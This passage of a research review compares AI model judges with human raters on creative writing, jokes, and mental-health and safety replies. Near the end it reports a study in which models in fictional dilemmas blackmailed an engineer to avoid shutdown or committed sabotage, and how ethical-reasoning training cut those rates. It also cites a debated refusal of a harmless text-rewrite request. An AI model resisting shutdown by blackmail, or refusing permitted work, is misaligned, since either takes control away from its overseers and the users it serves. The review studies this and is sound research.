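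The lowest score comes from *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025), which combines five datasets into a benchmark of 4,729 judgments. In one dataset, experts judged 1,120 pairs, each containing a human text and a model's text. GPT-4o agreed with the experts 7.5% of the time, o1 26%, DeepSeek-R1 32% and o3 68%. Pangram, a commercial detector of AI text, scored 100%, which means that the experts preferred the human text in every pair. GPT-4o therefore chose the model's text in 92.5% of pairs, far more often than the 50% expected from guessing.

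Three of these four judges did better when people had written both texts. In 300 pairs, most or all of which matched a passage by an award-winning author with a writing student's imitation of it, o1 rose to 69%, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 rose only to about chance, at 48% and 47%, and o3 stayed at 68%. The best model that Chakrabarty and colleagues trained for the purpose scored 67%. The judges may have recognized some of the published passages, so the higher scores may partly reflect recognition rather than skill. Still, the three gains suggest that much of those judges' error comes from a specific bias toward model prose. Researchers at Meta found the same bias when they compared model prose with expert prose (see the section on training experiments).

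Model judges' attraction to model prose probably doesn't come from post-training teaching them to favor predictable writing. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) found that post-training made models' own writing more predictable but barely changed their preference as judges. The paper measured this preference by estimating how much a judge's choice shifts toward a story as the story gets more predictable, with length held fixed. It first checked that each judge could tell a story from a ruined copy of it.

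### Lay readers and trained readers

A judge that favors model prose may still agree with many people. Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas, in *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, asked 60 people and 60 models to write five-sentence stories around three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". After removing unsuitable entries, they had 431 stories. Raters did not know who had written what, and scored creativity out of 5:

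| Raters | Stories by people | Stories by models |
|---|---|---|
| Two trained raters | 3.58 | 2.33 |
| 96 lay raters | 2.45 | 3.65 |
| Claude, Gemini and GPT-4 | 2.41 | 4.26 |

The lay raters and the model judges also gave higher scores to stories with more distinct words, and lower scores to stories whose content differed from the others written around the same three words. The trained raters gave higher scores to stories that differed from the others, and how much a story differed was by far the best predictor of their scores.

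Exposure may explain part of this gap. The phrase "in the heart of the" appeared 33 times in the models' stories. The trained raters read all 431 stories and must have grown tired of it, while each lay rater read about 14 and might have seen it once or twice. A judge that scores one story at a time also can't detect repetition across stories. If exposure is the cause, ordinary readers would come to agree with the trained raters after reading enough model prose, and regular users of an assistant read a lot of it.

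The study is weaker evidence about professional taste because its two trained raters were psychology graduate students with creative-writing experience. They also had to guess whether each story came from a person or a model, and were right 94% of the time, so a dislike of machine writing could have lowered the scores they gave the model-written stories.

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, used better-qualified experts: 28 writers, nearly all from leading American graduate programs in creative writing. The writers and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) imitated 50 celebrated authors, such as Han Kang and Margaret Atwood, in passages of up to 450 words. All of them worked from the same instructions and sample passages. The 28 writers then compared human and model passages blind, never judging their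 own, and so did 516 college-educated general readers. In a second condition, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the complete works of 30 of the authors. The study reports odds ratios, which correspond to these shares of choices that went to the model's passage:

| Comparison | Writing-program readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted models, writing quality | 27% | 57% |
| Prompted models, closeness to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
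| Fine-tuned model, writing quality | 58% | 70% |
| Fine-tuned model, closeness to the author's style | 74% | 80% |

With prompting alone, experts and general readers disagreed about which passages were better written. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the model's writing, general readers by a wider margin. The experts had therefore objected to habits that fine-tuning removed, not to machine writing itself. The AI detector Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted passages as AI text but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Stylistic features, chiefly the density of clichés, accounted for about 16% of the link between detectability and the experts' dislike in the prompted passages, and almost none of it after fine-tuning.

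Experts also agreed with each other more than general readers did. Corrected for chance, the experts' agreement about writing quality was 0.41 for prompted passages and 0.67 for fine-tuned ones, compared with 0.08 and 0.12 for general readers. General readers as a group clearly leaned toward the model's prose, but one reader's choice is a very weak predictor of another's.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, examined the reasons that 131 lay readers and the same 28 writers gave for their preferences. Lay readers praised passages that flowed well or were easy to follow. One complained that an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is famous for long sentences, had unbearably long ones. The writers quoted particular lines and discussed the narrator's perspective, the imagery and the syntax. But one writer, after learning that a model had written a passage they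 had preferred, admitted to "looking primarily for just readability".

### From matching the crowd to having taste

Researchers often conclude that model judges can assess creative work because the judges have been shown to agree with people. *LLM Review* (2026), for example, cites results "comparable to human evaluators, even on creativity tasks" and on that basis uses GPT-4o to score each science-fiction story three times. Repeated scoring does not correct the kind of preference that put GPT-4o at 7.5% agreement with experts. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026), by contrast, holds that judges cannot reliably tell good writing from bad, and instead measures narrower properties, such as whether a mystery stays unresolved.

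A model judge that agrees with readers may not share their taste. One reason is that it can favor the same group of stories overall without responding to individual stories as readers do. The model judges in Ismayilzada and colleagues' study favored the same group of stories as lay readers, but the judge that Tutone and colleagues tested could not predict which stories people would find surprising. Predicting responses to individual stories matters more in post-training, because all the drafts come from the model being trained.

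General readers' preferences overlap only slightly, so a judge trained on their pooled votes can learn little beyond what they share. For the lay readers in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's study, the shared preferences seem to be for fluency and clarity. A policy trained to maximize these virtues would please many people a little. But what made a particular reader love a particular story is mostly absent from the pooled votes, so the judge cannot reward it.

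A model judge that matches professional writers' taste may not predict what ordinary readers prefer. The benchmark by Chakrabarty and colleagues includes 1,959 pairs judged by ordinary users of LM Arena, a website where people compare chatbot answers. On those pairs, o3 scored 60% and GPT-4o scored 55%. A reward model trained on professional writers' edits did best on the whole benchmark but scored 51% on these pairs, about the same as guessing. The difference matters when researchers evaluate new reward models. *EnGRICH* (2026), which trains reward models on human critiques, uses the LM Arena pairs and *LitBench* as its writing tests, both of which measure popular preference.

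A defender of model judges could ask why expert taste should count for more. Most people who ask an assistant for a story have no degree in creative writing, and if they prefer fluent prose, a judge that rewards it serves them. The experts' higher agreement doesn't settle the question, since all 28 lived in the United States and most had been through similar programs, which may have taught them similar preferences. The better argument for experts is that, because of their exposure, they notice early what other readers will tire of later. Researchers could test this prediction by having ordinary readers read several hundred model stories and rate the first and last batches.

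### What experts can pass on to a judge

A developer who wants expert taste can ask experts for edits, as Chakrabarty and colleagues did. Professional writers had revised 1,282 model-written paragraphs, cutting clichés and needless explanation, and had scored each paragraph before and after. Each revision gives a pair in which the edited version should be preferred. A reward model trained on 1,000 of these paragraphs scored 74% on the benchmark, against 64% for o3 and 41% for GPT-4o.

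Part of that lead came from recognizing model prose, since Pangram scored 65% without measuring quality. The follow-up test is more convincing because models wrote all the texts. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B produced 100 first drafts, fine-tuned versions of the same models wrote 20 revisions of each, and the reward model picked the best revision. Nine professional writers then ranked that revision, a random revision and the first draft. Their average ranks were 1.58, 2.09 and 2.26, where 1 is best. An individual writer agreed with the reward model 55% of the time when two scores differed by half a point or less, and 80% of the time when they differed by more than three points. A reward model trained on edits to about a thousand paragraphs could therefore pick revisions that professionals, on average, preferred to the first drafts, at least when it had 20 to choose from.

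Model judges also do better when they are given a good example of the finished text. *RAVEL* (2026) had 36 annotators with writing backgrounds rate model outputs, then removed parts of a judge's instructions to see which mattered. A high-quality reference text mattered most, improving the judge's performance by 36% on end-to-end writing tasks. Every new kind of request needs its own reference text, which limits how cheap such a judge can be.

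Written criteria seem to help less. Rubrics had only a small effect in Chen and colleagues' tests, and a study of business proposals found a similar problem. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) used nine experts' descriptions of their backgrounds and criteria to edit Llama 3.1 8B so that it would predict each expert's scores. Adding the stated criteria to the background information lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts and raised it for one. The model matched the experts' scores exactly 36% of the time for technical validity but only 4% of the time for innovativeness, which is the quality closer to what readers want from fiction.

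Lin and colleagues suggest that much expert judgment is tacit, and that the written criteria therefore leave out what the experts do. The experts also wrote their criteria after scoring, and may have been rationalizing. But Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, and a stronger one might make better use of the same criteria.

Experts also change their minds. When Lin and colleagues had experts rescore some proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, although none moved by more than one point. The reported percentages are consistent with a sample of eight scores, so this is only slight support for updating a model judge's labels as tastes change.

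## Humor: whether model judges laugh at the same jokes as people

Four studies have compared model judges with people on jokes, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Two found little relation between models' choices and people's. A third concluded that its judge matched people's preferences well above chance, and the fourth that a judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. Much of the conflict arises because the researchers used different jokes and measured agreement differently.

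### Relatable jokes and novel ones

Oogiri is a Japanese comedy game in which players give a funny reply to a prompt. One prompt asked for a line to say while tearing up a coupon. A popular human reply was "A funeral director shouldn't say things like, 'See you next time!'" GPT-4.1's reply was a question about whether the coupon now had zero calories. People rated the human reply 2 out of 4 for funniness and the model's reply 0.75.

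The example comes from *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (Sakabe, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which used 200 prompts, half of them pictures. For each prompt, the researchers collected top-voted, average and lowest-voted human replies from a humor website, jokes by three models, a serious reply, and an irrelevant reply that had won on a different prompt. Four native Japanese speakers rated each reply for funniness and five other qualities, and GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 rated the same replies.

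The models' funniness ratings correlated with people's at 0.17 (Gemini), 0.22 (GPT-4.1) and 0.27 (Claude). A correlation of 1 means that two sets of ratings order the replies identically, and random ratings would score about 0. On jokes written by models, the kind a judge has to score in post-training, the correlations ranged from −0.07 to 0.15.

People gave the irrelevant replies an average of 0.68 for funniness, while Gemini gave them 3.29, GPT-4.1 2.41 and Claude 2.18. In people's ratings, funniness was most closely associated with "empathy", which the study defined as how relatable a reply was. In the models' ratings, it was most closely associated with novelty. These patterns fit the scores for the irrelevant replies well, since a punchline from another prompt is novel but hard to relate to, but they don't prove that relatability makes people laugh.

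The low correlations could also come from noisy human ratings. Sakabe and colleagues don't report how well their raters agreed, but their average scores allow a rough check. The raters were separate from the website's voters, yet on average they gave 2.56 to the replies with the most votes, 1.91 to those in the middle and 1.23 to those with the fewest. Given how widely scores varied within each group, a reply's group alone could have predicted the new ratings with a correlation of about 0.64. People therefore share a good deal of taste, at least when the jokes differ widely in quality. GPT-4.1 missed most of these differences, giving the same three groups 2.64, 2.60 and 2.46.

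### Choosing one card out of ten

In Cards Against Humanity, a party game with deliberately crude jokes, players complete a prompt with the funniest card in their hand. *Cards Against LLMs* (Fettach, Bied and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4 and GPT-5.2 on 4,947 rounds in which an online player had chosen one of ten cards. Each model received every round twice, with the cards reshuffled.

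The models picked the player's card 13–18% of the time, compared with 10% for random picks. Only one player saw each hand, so nobody knows how often a second player would have made the same choice. Always choosing the card that had won most often in other rounds, without looking at the prompt, matched the player 19% of the time. This gives some idea of what was possible, though the method had the advantage of learning from the same website's players.

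The models agreed with one another 21–45% of the time, and Fettach and colleagues conclude that they have converged on a sense of humor that differs from people's. The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because judges that knew popular taste perfectly would also agree with each other more often than with individual players. If 20% of players chose the most popular card in each hand, two such judges would both pick that card every time, so they would agree with each other 100% of the time and with a random player only 20% of the time.

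The content of the models' choices is better evidence. Cards about bodies and bodily fluids made up 31–40% of the picks for every model except GPT-5.2, compared with 21% for players. All five models chose cards about politics and society (6–8% against 14%) and identity (3–5% against 10%) less often than players did. Fettach and colleagues suggest that safety training may have taught the models to avoid these subjects.

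The models also favored certain positions in the list. DeepSeek-V3.2 picked the third card unusually often, and Grok 4 the last. A statistical model given only the cards' topics and positions, not the prompt, predicted 17% to 36% of picks, depending on the model. Fettach and colleagues use both biases to explain why the models agreed with one another. However, they measured that agreement between different shuffles of the same hand, so a shared preference for the third position would have made two models pick different cards. Shared preferences about content are the more likely explanation.

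### When the people barely agree

The more favorable results come from two studies by the same researchers, who asked people to compare jokes that models had written about news headlines. In *HumorGen*, Ajayi and Mitra (2026) trained a small model to write jokes, using Llama 3.3 70B to rank the training examples. To check this judge, they had three master's students in computer science or AI each choose the funnier joke in 60 pairs.

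The judge matched the majority on 58.3% of the pairs, where chance would give 50%. With only 60 pairs, the margin of error runs from about 46% to 70%, so the result may be due to chance, though Ajayi and Mitra call it well above chance. The students hardly agreed with each other either. All three made the same choice on 31.7% of pairs, where guessing would give 25%. So any two students agreed on about 54% of pairs on average, compared with 52.4% for the judge and a single student.

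Ajayi and Mitra (2026), in *HumorRank*, ran a similar check with three master's students and 90 pairs in which both jokes were meant to be reasonably funny. The Llama judge agreed with the students about as well as they agreed with each other. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, was 0.43–0.46 between the judge and one student and 0.33–0.45 between pairs of students.

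Guessing normally gives an alpha of 0, so these values look moderately good. But the researchers recorded each vote as the name of the model that wrote the winning joke. With nine models in the study, the formula expects two people who guess to name the same model only about one time in nine. In fact each pair contains jokes by just two models, so guessers agree half the time. If all nine models won equally often and nobody declared a tie, the alpha for pure guessing would be

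$$\alpha = 1-\frac{1/2}{8/9} \approx 0.44.$$

The students and the judge both scored about what guessing would produce. The exact value for guessing depends on which models appeared in the 90 pairs, but the *HumorGen* data support the same conclusion. In those data, the judge and the students agreed with one another about 53% of the time on average, and alpha was still 0.41. The judge may have matched the human raters only because everyone's choices on these pairs were close to random.

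### Judges that agree with each other

The main result of *HumorRank* is the agreement between two model judges, with no human judgments involved. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B separately judged thousands of pairs of jokes written by nine models, and the researchers used each judge's verdicts to rank the models. The two rankings put 34 of the 36 pairs of models in the same order. Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders, was therefore 34/36 − 2/36 = 0.889. Tau is about 0 for unrelated rankings and 1 for identical ones.

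This shows that the ranking depends little on which of the two judges produced it, but not that people would rank the models the same way. Two judges that always chose the more absurd joke would have a tau of 1, even if the audience hated absurdity.

The researchers had also selected these judges from a larger group. They rejected GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two others, partly because some of them favored their own jokes. Gemini chose its own joke in 87.5% of the pairs that included one, whereas the Llama judge chose Gemini's jokes 62.6% of the time on a larger set. This was a good reason to reject Gemini, but the *HumorGen* paper also gives another, that Gemini's rankings were less consistent with those of the selected judges. When judges are selected partly for agreeing with each other, their agreement is weaker evidence that their rankings are right.

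Ranking models is also much easier than judging individual jokes. On one benchmark, GPT-5 won 84% of its comparisons and the weakest model won less than 7%, so even a poor judge of humor could put them in order. In the Oogiri study, all three judges ranked Gemini's jokes first, GPT-4.1's second and Claude's third, as people did, but their judgments of those models' individual jokes had close to zero correlation with people's. A developer could use such a judge to compare finished models, but it would give little guidance in training.

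When a model scores jokes one at a time, the scores can barely distinguish them. Ajayi and Mitra had Llama score about 12,000 jokes on four qualities, and 88.5% of them got the same total of 70 out of 100, so they switched to pairwise comparisons.

### Strange taste or personal taste

These results could mean that models have a stable sense of humor that differs from ours, or that humor is so personal that no judge could do much better.

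People agreed that the irrelevant Oogiri replies weren't funny, but the models didn't, which suggests that models have a different sense of humor. The models' preferences are also fairly stable, since each model in the card game chose the same card again in 50–63% of reshuffled rounds. The pairs of model-written jokes suggest instead that humor is personal, because three fairly similar students could hardly agree on them. So the models' taste does seem to differ from people's when jokes vary widely in quality, but it is unclear whether people share any taste when jokes are close in quality. This is a problem for developers, because several jokes by one model on one prompt are mostly close in quality.

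Humor may also be neither universal nor purely personal, but shared within an audience. Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026), in *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, trained judges on three sets of human votes: Reddit votes, choices by paid raters, and choices by visitors to a joke-comparison website. Each row below shows how often a judge trained on one group picked the joke that each group preferred:

| Trained on | Reddit | Paid raters | Website visitors |
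|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 83% | 52% | 51% |
| Paid raters | 72% | 64% | 66% |
| Website visitors | 61% | 61% | 77% |

The judge trained on Reddit predicted Reddit's votes well but did no better than chance on the other groups. The other two judges did better outside their own groups, so some of what makes a joke work is common to all three. The judges' accuracy of 64–83% within their own groups also suggests that humor isn't entirely personal, although the researchers made the website task easier by leaving out comparisons in which visitors found both jokes good or both bad. An untrained model asked to pick the better joke scored only 32–41%.

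Tikhonov and Ivanov then generated 50 candidate jokes for each prompt and used the judge trained on website visitors to select one. Their system won the English and Chinese parts of a contest decided by human votes and came second in Spanish. The contest didn't compare the selected jokes with the rejected ones, so it is unclear how much the judge contributed.

Model judges agree with people more closely on whether a joke is acceptable than on whether it is funny. In *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026), expert raters and two model judges scored jokes for acceptability and social sensitivity. Their agreement was 0.60–0.85 on a scale where 0 is chance and near misses count as partial agreement. A model judge could therefore help filter out offensive jokes even if it couldn't identify the funny ones.

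### What an audience could add

A study that separated the two readings would need many more raters for each joke. Researchers could split the raters at random into two groups and see how well one group's average predicts the other's. If the ratings of any two people have a correlation of r, the averages of two groups of k people should have a correlation of

$$\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}.$$

If two people's ratings correlate at r = 0.1 on average, the average ratings of two groups should correlate at 0.31 for groups of four and 0.77 for groups of 30. If large groups predicted each other's ratings well and the model judge didn't, the judge would be at fault. We could conclude little about the judge from a poor score if the groups also failed to predict each other.

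The researchers would also need to know who the raters are. They could recruit several audiences and test whether a model judge predicts each audience's ratings better than members of the other audiences do. They should record laughter as well as ratings, because people may rate a joke as clever without finding it funny. Laughter depends on delivery and on whether others are laughing, so the same performer would need to tell all the jokes to comparable crowds.

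No published experiment appears to have trained a language model on laughter from a live audience. The closest, *Comedic Fool's Gold* (Larson, 2026), used a model in place of the audience. The model being trained chatted with a second model about everyday tasks, such as sorting a supply closet, while a third predicted how the second would respond. Part of the reward was the probability that this response would begin with laughter.

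The predicted probability of laughter was easy to manipulate. It typically rose by a factor of nearly 600 when Larson added "Haha!" to the policy's replies, and laughter from the other speaker raised it too. Larson then deleted most laughter from the text that the audience model saw and trained the policy again. The policy's humor score rose by 0.009, or very roughly an 18% increase in the predicted probability of laughter, but missed the target of 0.015 set in advance. No person rated the conversations, so the gain may not mean that the policy became funnier.

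Ajayi and Mitra trained their joke-writing model further on 998 jokes by a professional stand-up comedian. Its rating fell from 1,084 to 653, a gap that large meaning it would lose more than nine in ten comparisons with the earlier version. They attribute the drop to the difference between jokes for performance and jokes for reading, and the model did start producing formulaic "Why did..." jokes. But the rating came from the Llama judge, and nobody tested the new jokes on an audience.

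## Borderline safety requests: model graders compared with clinicians and other raters

Model judges agree with people more closely on whether a joke is acceptable than on whether it is funny. Safety may likewise be easier for them to judge when written rules settle the request, as they often do. Rules help less when someone sounds desperate without mentioning suicide, when a medical question omits a fact that the answer depends on, or when the same words could have come from a novelist or a criminal. In several recent studies of mental health and medical replies, model judges agreed with clinicians about as well as clinicians agreed with each other. These results are only partly reassuring, because agreement depends heavily on how much the scoring criteria have already decided.

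### Two verdicts on one reply

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) is a test of 718 simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm. In one example, a user writes, "i cant see it getting better. whats even the point of trying anymore". The sample rubric gives a reply 12 points for acknowledging the user's pain without treating hopelessness as a fact, and 18 for mentioning 988, the American crisis line.

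Suppose the assistant replies that this sounds exhausting, that 988 takes calls and texts at any hour, and that it would like to hear what has been weighing on the user most. The reply earns all 30 points. Now suppose a further criterion, worth 15 points, requires the reply to recognize a possible risk of suicide. One clinician passes the reply because giving a crisis number clearly shows that the assistant recognized the risk. Another fails it because the assistant never asked about suicide, and a user who is considering it may conclude that nobody noticed. The reply scores 100% if it passes the new criterion and 67% if it fails. A policy trained on the second clinician's verdict would learn to ask about suicide directly.

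Rein and colleagues found this disagreement in their own ratings. Pairs of their three clinicians agreed only 75% of the time on whether a reply had identified the user's distress, the lowest rate for any of the seven kinds of criterion. The guidelines did not specify whether a reply must name the danger or may simply act on it. Difficulty recognizing distress does not explain the disagreement, since agreement was no worse when the user only hinted at distress.

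### How far clinicians agree

In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies to users in serious distress. They agreed 71–77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, and how much depends on the share of replies rated desirable, which OpenAI did not report. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be 0.42–0.54 if that share were 50%, but only 0.09–0.28 if it were 80%.

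Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, looked for the reasons behind such disagreements. After a 90-minute calibration session, three psychiatrists rated 360 model replies for eight qualities on five-point scales. Differences between the replies accounted for only 9–30% of the variation in ratings, depending on the quality being rated. The psychiatrists disagreed more about replies on suicide, self-harm and psychosis than about replies on ADHD.

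Those percentages overstate the disagreement. The ratings were typically about half a point from the three psychiatrists' average. When most replies are similar in quality, even small differences between raters outweigh the differences between replies.

The ratings for "boundaries", meaning how clearly a reply conveyed the limits of an AI, are harder to explain away. One psychiatrist gave a 2 to 92% of replies, including 163 of the 170 that a colleague rated 4. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. The colleague was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. Averaging a 2 and a 4 gives a 3, which represents neither view.

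Experts also disagree more when facts are missing. OpenAI's HealthBench includes 60,896 verdicts by physicians on whether a medical answer met a given criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. The rate was 28.0% when the question lacked context or had ambiguous wording, 13.4% when the medicine itself was uncertain, and 13.2% when nothing was uncertain.

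Physicians might disagree, for example, when a parent asks how much fever medicine to give a child without mentioning the child's weight. One physician wants the assistant to ask for the weight first, while another wants it to give a cautious general answer now because the parent may not write back. Criteria about seeking context produced the most disagreement, at 30%, but missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Most of the rest remains unexplained.

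### Judges against clinicians

GPT-4.1, the judge that HealthBench's creators used, agreed with physicians 55–75% of the time, the same range as agreement between physicians. On *DistressBench*, a panel of newer models (Claude Opus 4.8, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 3.1 Pro), deciding by majority vote, agreed with individual clinicians more (kappa 0.73) than the clinicians agreed with each other (kappa 0.64). Rein and colleagues chose this panel as the best of 455, but that selection raised its score very little, since the panel ranked 308th still reached 0.72.

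The panel had an advantage over the clinicians, because a vote among three judges cancels some of the mistakes a single rater makes. Its kappa with the clinicians' majority verdict was 0.82, and the two figures together allow a rough estimate of how often it agreed with them. When all three clinicians gave the same verdict, the panel matched them about 97% of the time. On the quarter of criteria where they split, any verdict contradicts at least one clinician, and the panel sided with the majority about three times in four.

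*K-Bench* (2026), another test on high-risk mental health conversations, reports that its judge agreed with the clinicians' consensus on how severe a user's risk was 82.5% of the time, while pairs of clinicians agreed with each other 75.3% of the time. These two figures aren't directly comparable. If the clinicians' mistakes are independent, 75.3% agreement between pairs implies that each clinician matches the consensus about 86% of the time, so the judge may be slightly worse than a typical clinician.

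*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) made a fairer comparison by adding a GPT-4o judge to the clinicians as one more rater. Reliability was 0.76 with the judge and 0.77 without it. Results across medicine are more mixed. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), none of eight off-the-shelf models matched the agreement between physicians on all five clinical tasks, and the three strongest disagreed with each other even when applying the same rubric to the same answers.

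OpenAI's automated evaluation found that an updated GPT-5 complied with the company's desired behavior in 92% of difficult mental health conversations, up from 27% for the previous version. OpenAI did not report how often these automated verdicts matched those of clinicians. Clinicians found 39% fewer undesired replies from the update than from GPT-4o, but this cannot confirm the automated result, which used a different model as the baseline.

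Much of the agreement in these studies seems to come from the rubric. Rein and colleagues' three clinicians reached a kappa of 0.64 on specific criteria. When the same clinicians rated how safe each assistant turn in those conversations was and whether they would send it, kappa was only 0.03 for safety and 0.05 for willingness to send, almost no better than chance. Kappa can be misleadingly low when nearly every item gets the same rating, but the researchers considered these broader ratings unreliable and discarded them.

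To apply a criterion such as "provides 988", a rater checks whether the reply includes the number. The clinician who wrote the criterion had already made the harder decision that this user needed it. Model judges are good at this kind of checking, but there is much less evidence that they can judge whether a whole reply was good care. Rein and colleagues found that their total score was only weakly related to clinicians' overall judgment.

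### What a majority label discards

Most datasets cannot show whether a dissenting rater misread the conversation or holds a different standard. In HealthBench, 94% of cases have verdicts from exactly two physicians, so nearly every disagreement is a tie.

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, recruited 123 Americans of different ages and ethnic groups to rate the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. They removed 19 raters for poor work, which left 104 sets of ratings per conversation, compared with the usual three to five. A second set of 990 conversations has 60–70 raters per conversation, from India and the United States.

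If 30% of the population would call a conversation unsafe, a randomly chosen panel of three will call it unsafe by majority vote about 22% of the time. A majority of 104 raters will almost never do so, and the researchers can estimate the true share to within about nine percentage points.

Researchers can also see who objected. Suppose 31 of the 104 raters call each of two conversations unsafe. In the first, the objections are spread evenly across every group. In the second, they come from 20 of the 25 raters in one group and only 11 of the other 79. Careless mistakes would almost never produce the second pattern. Because everyone rated every conversation, researchers can also check whether the people who objected to one conversation objected to similar ones, as people with a consistent standard would.

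A majority label marks both conversations as safe, just like a conversation nobody objected to. A judge trained on such labels can't learn the difference, and a policy trained against that judge gets full reward for a reply that 80% of one group considers unsafe. Adding raters makes the majority label more stable but doesn't restore the minority's view. To preserve that view, developers would have to record the share of raters who objected and, where possible, who they were.

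Even filtering out bad raters can remove someone who is applying a real standard. Aroyo and colleagues dropped people who gave every conversation the same label, which is a sensible sign of carelessness. But the psychiatrist who gave 92% of replies a 2 for boundaries came close to this pattern on that one quality, and gave a considered reason for it in the interview.

Majority labels are a reasonable way to set a standard, since an assistant can send only one reply, but using them still means choosing whose risk matters more. Jafari and colleagues point out that strict boundaries may drive away people who have no other support, while loose ones may fail people in acute crisis. They suggest asking experts to declare their clinical approach before rating, and treating strong disagreement as a reason for caution or human review.

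### Judges that read the policy

Some disagreement between people is error, and model judges have an advantage there. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, gave people and models the same long policies on harassment (more than 300 lines), hate speech and nonviolent crime. In about 118 of 392 conversations, three people did not all agree on whether the user had criminal intent, compared with about 33 for GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1. On harassment the gap was negligible, with disagreement in about 17 conversations for people and 15 for models.

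Berlin and Swanda found that in cases where the human and model majorities differed, people had often put the conversation in a neighboring category or reacted to alarming words without working through the policy. People struggle to keep hundreds of lines of rules in mind, whereas a model processes the whole policy again for each conversation.

Detailed policies can also settle some cases that look like matters of taste. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed about the user's intent in 24 of every 1,000 ordinary ChatGPT conversations when given a one-paragraph definition of harassment, and in one of every 1,000 when given the full policy, which explicitly excludes fiction that targets no real person. Berlin and Swanda, who work for Cisco, which sells AI security products, use the remaining disagreements to find gaps in a policy. A model drafts a new ruling for each gap, and a person accepts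 or rejects it.

Most of the disagreements checked by hand were ambiguous. The models cited different but real provisions of the policy, and a human adjudicator could choose between them only by bringing in a view about how suspicious to be of the user. For requests with both harmful and ordinary uses, the decision depends mostly on that view. Labeling the policy's strictness "high" or "moderate" didn't help, because the models interpreted those words differently too.

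Judges disagree far more on requests designed to bring rules into conflict. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that set one value against another, such as a request for a thrilling story about two 14-year-old shoplifters with no moral lesson. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then read OpenAI's published rules for its models and judged whether 5,000 of those models' replies complied. Pairs of judges agreed 68–77% of the time, with an overall kappa of 0.42. Claude found a problem in 48% of replies, while the other two found one in about 36%.

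In one case, a user asked for a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust to be rewritten in slang and emojis, and the assistant declined. Gemini rated the refusal acceptable under a rule that lets the assistant push back when a request runs against the user's interests, while Claude rated it unacceptable under a rule that lets users transform text they provide. Both readings are defensible. These figures cover only models, so they don't show whether people would have agreed more.

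The way developers combine such verdicts can affect the results more than the verdicts themselves. On the requests where OpenAI's models differed most from each other, all five models were judged to break the rules 9.7% of the time when at least two of the three judges had to object, and 49.4% of the time when one objection was enough. More recent judges still differ; in *BMMS* (2026), a study of how well models follow their developers' rules, GPT-4o was found to violate firm rules in 9, 14 or 17 of the same 40 tests, depending on the judge.

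More detailed rules may make judges agree more without making them more accurate. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) examined a different task, in which models decided whether an automatic verifier could check a given rule. Where a fuller specification reduced disagreement, it also moved the models further from the correct answer. Swapping the specification's worked examples for equally correct ones changed accuracy from 58% to 76%. Borderline safety requests usually have no answer key that would reveal such a shift.

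### Teaching reasons instead of collecting verdicts

Showing a model the reasons for good behavior may help more than improving the judge's verdicts. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained Claude models to behave well in fictional dilemmas where they could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on about 10,000 transcripts that a model judge had filtered to exclude misbehavior reduced the rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. When the transcripts also showed the assistant explaining its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

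A much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant advised users on their own ethical dilemmas, worked equally well. Claude wrote these conversations and then revised its advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that revision, the rate of misbehavior was 19%. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

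This is good evidence that models can turn written principles into effective training material with few or no new human judgments, but weaker evidence about borderline requests. Although the advice conversations resemble such requests, the tests measured blackmail, sabotage and similar acts, which almost everyone condemns. They didn't measure whether users or professionals would find the advice sound. People at Anthropic had also written the constitution, so the experiments tested how well a model can learn a given standard without evaluating the standard itself.

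### Who sets the standard

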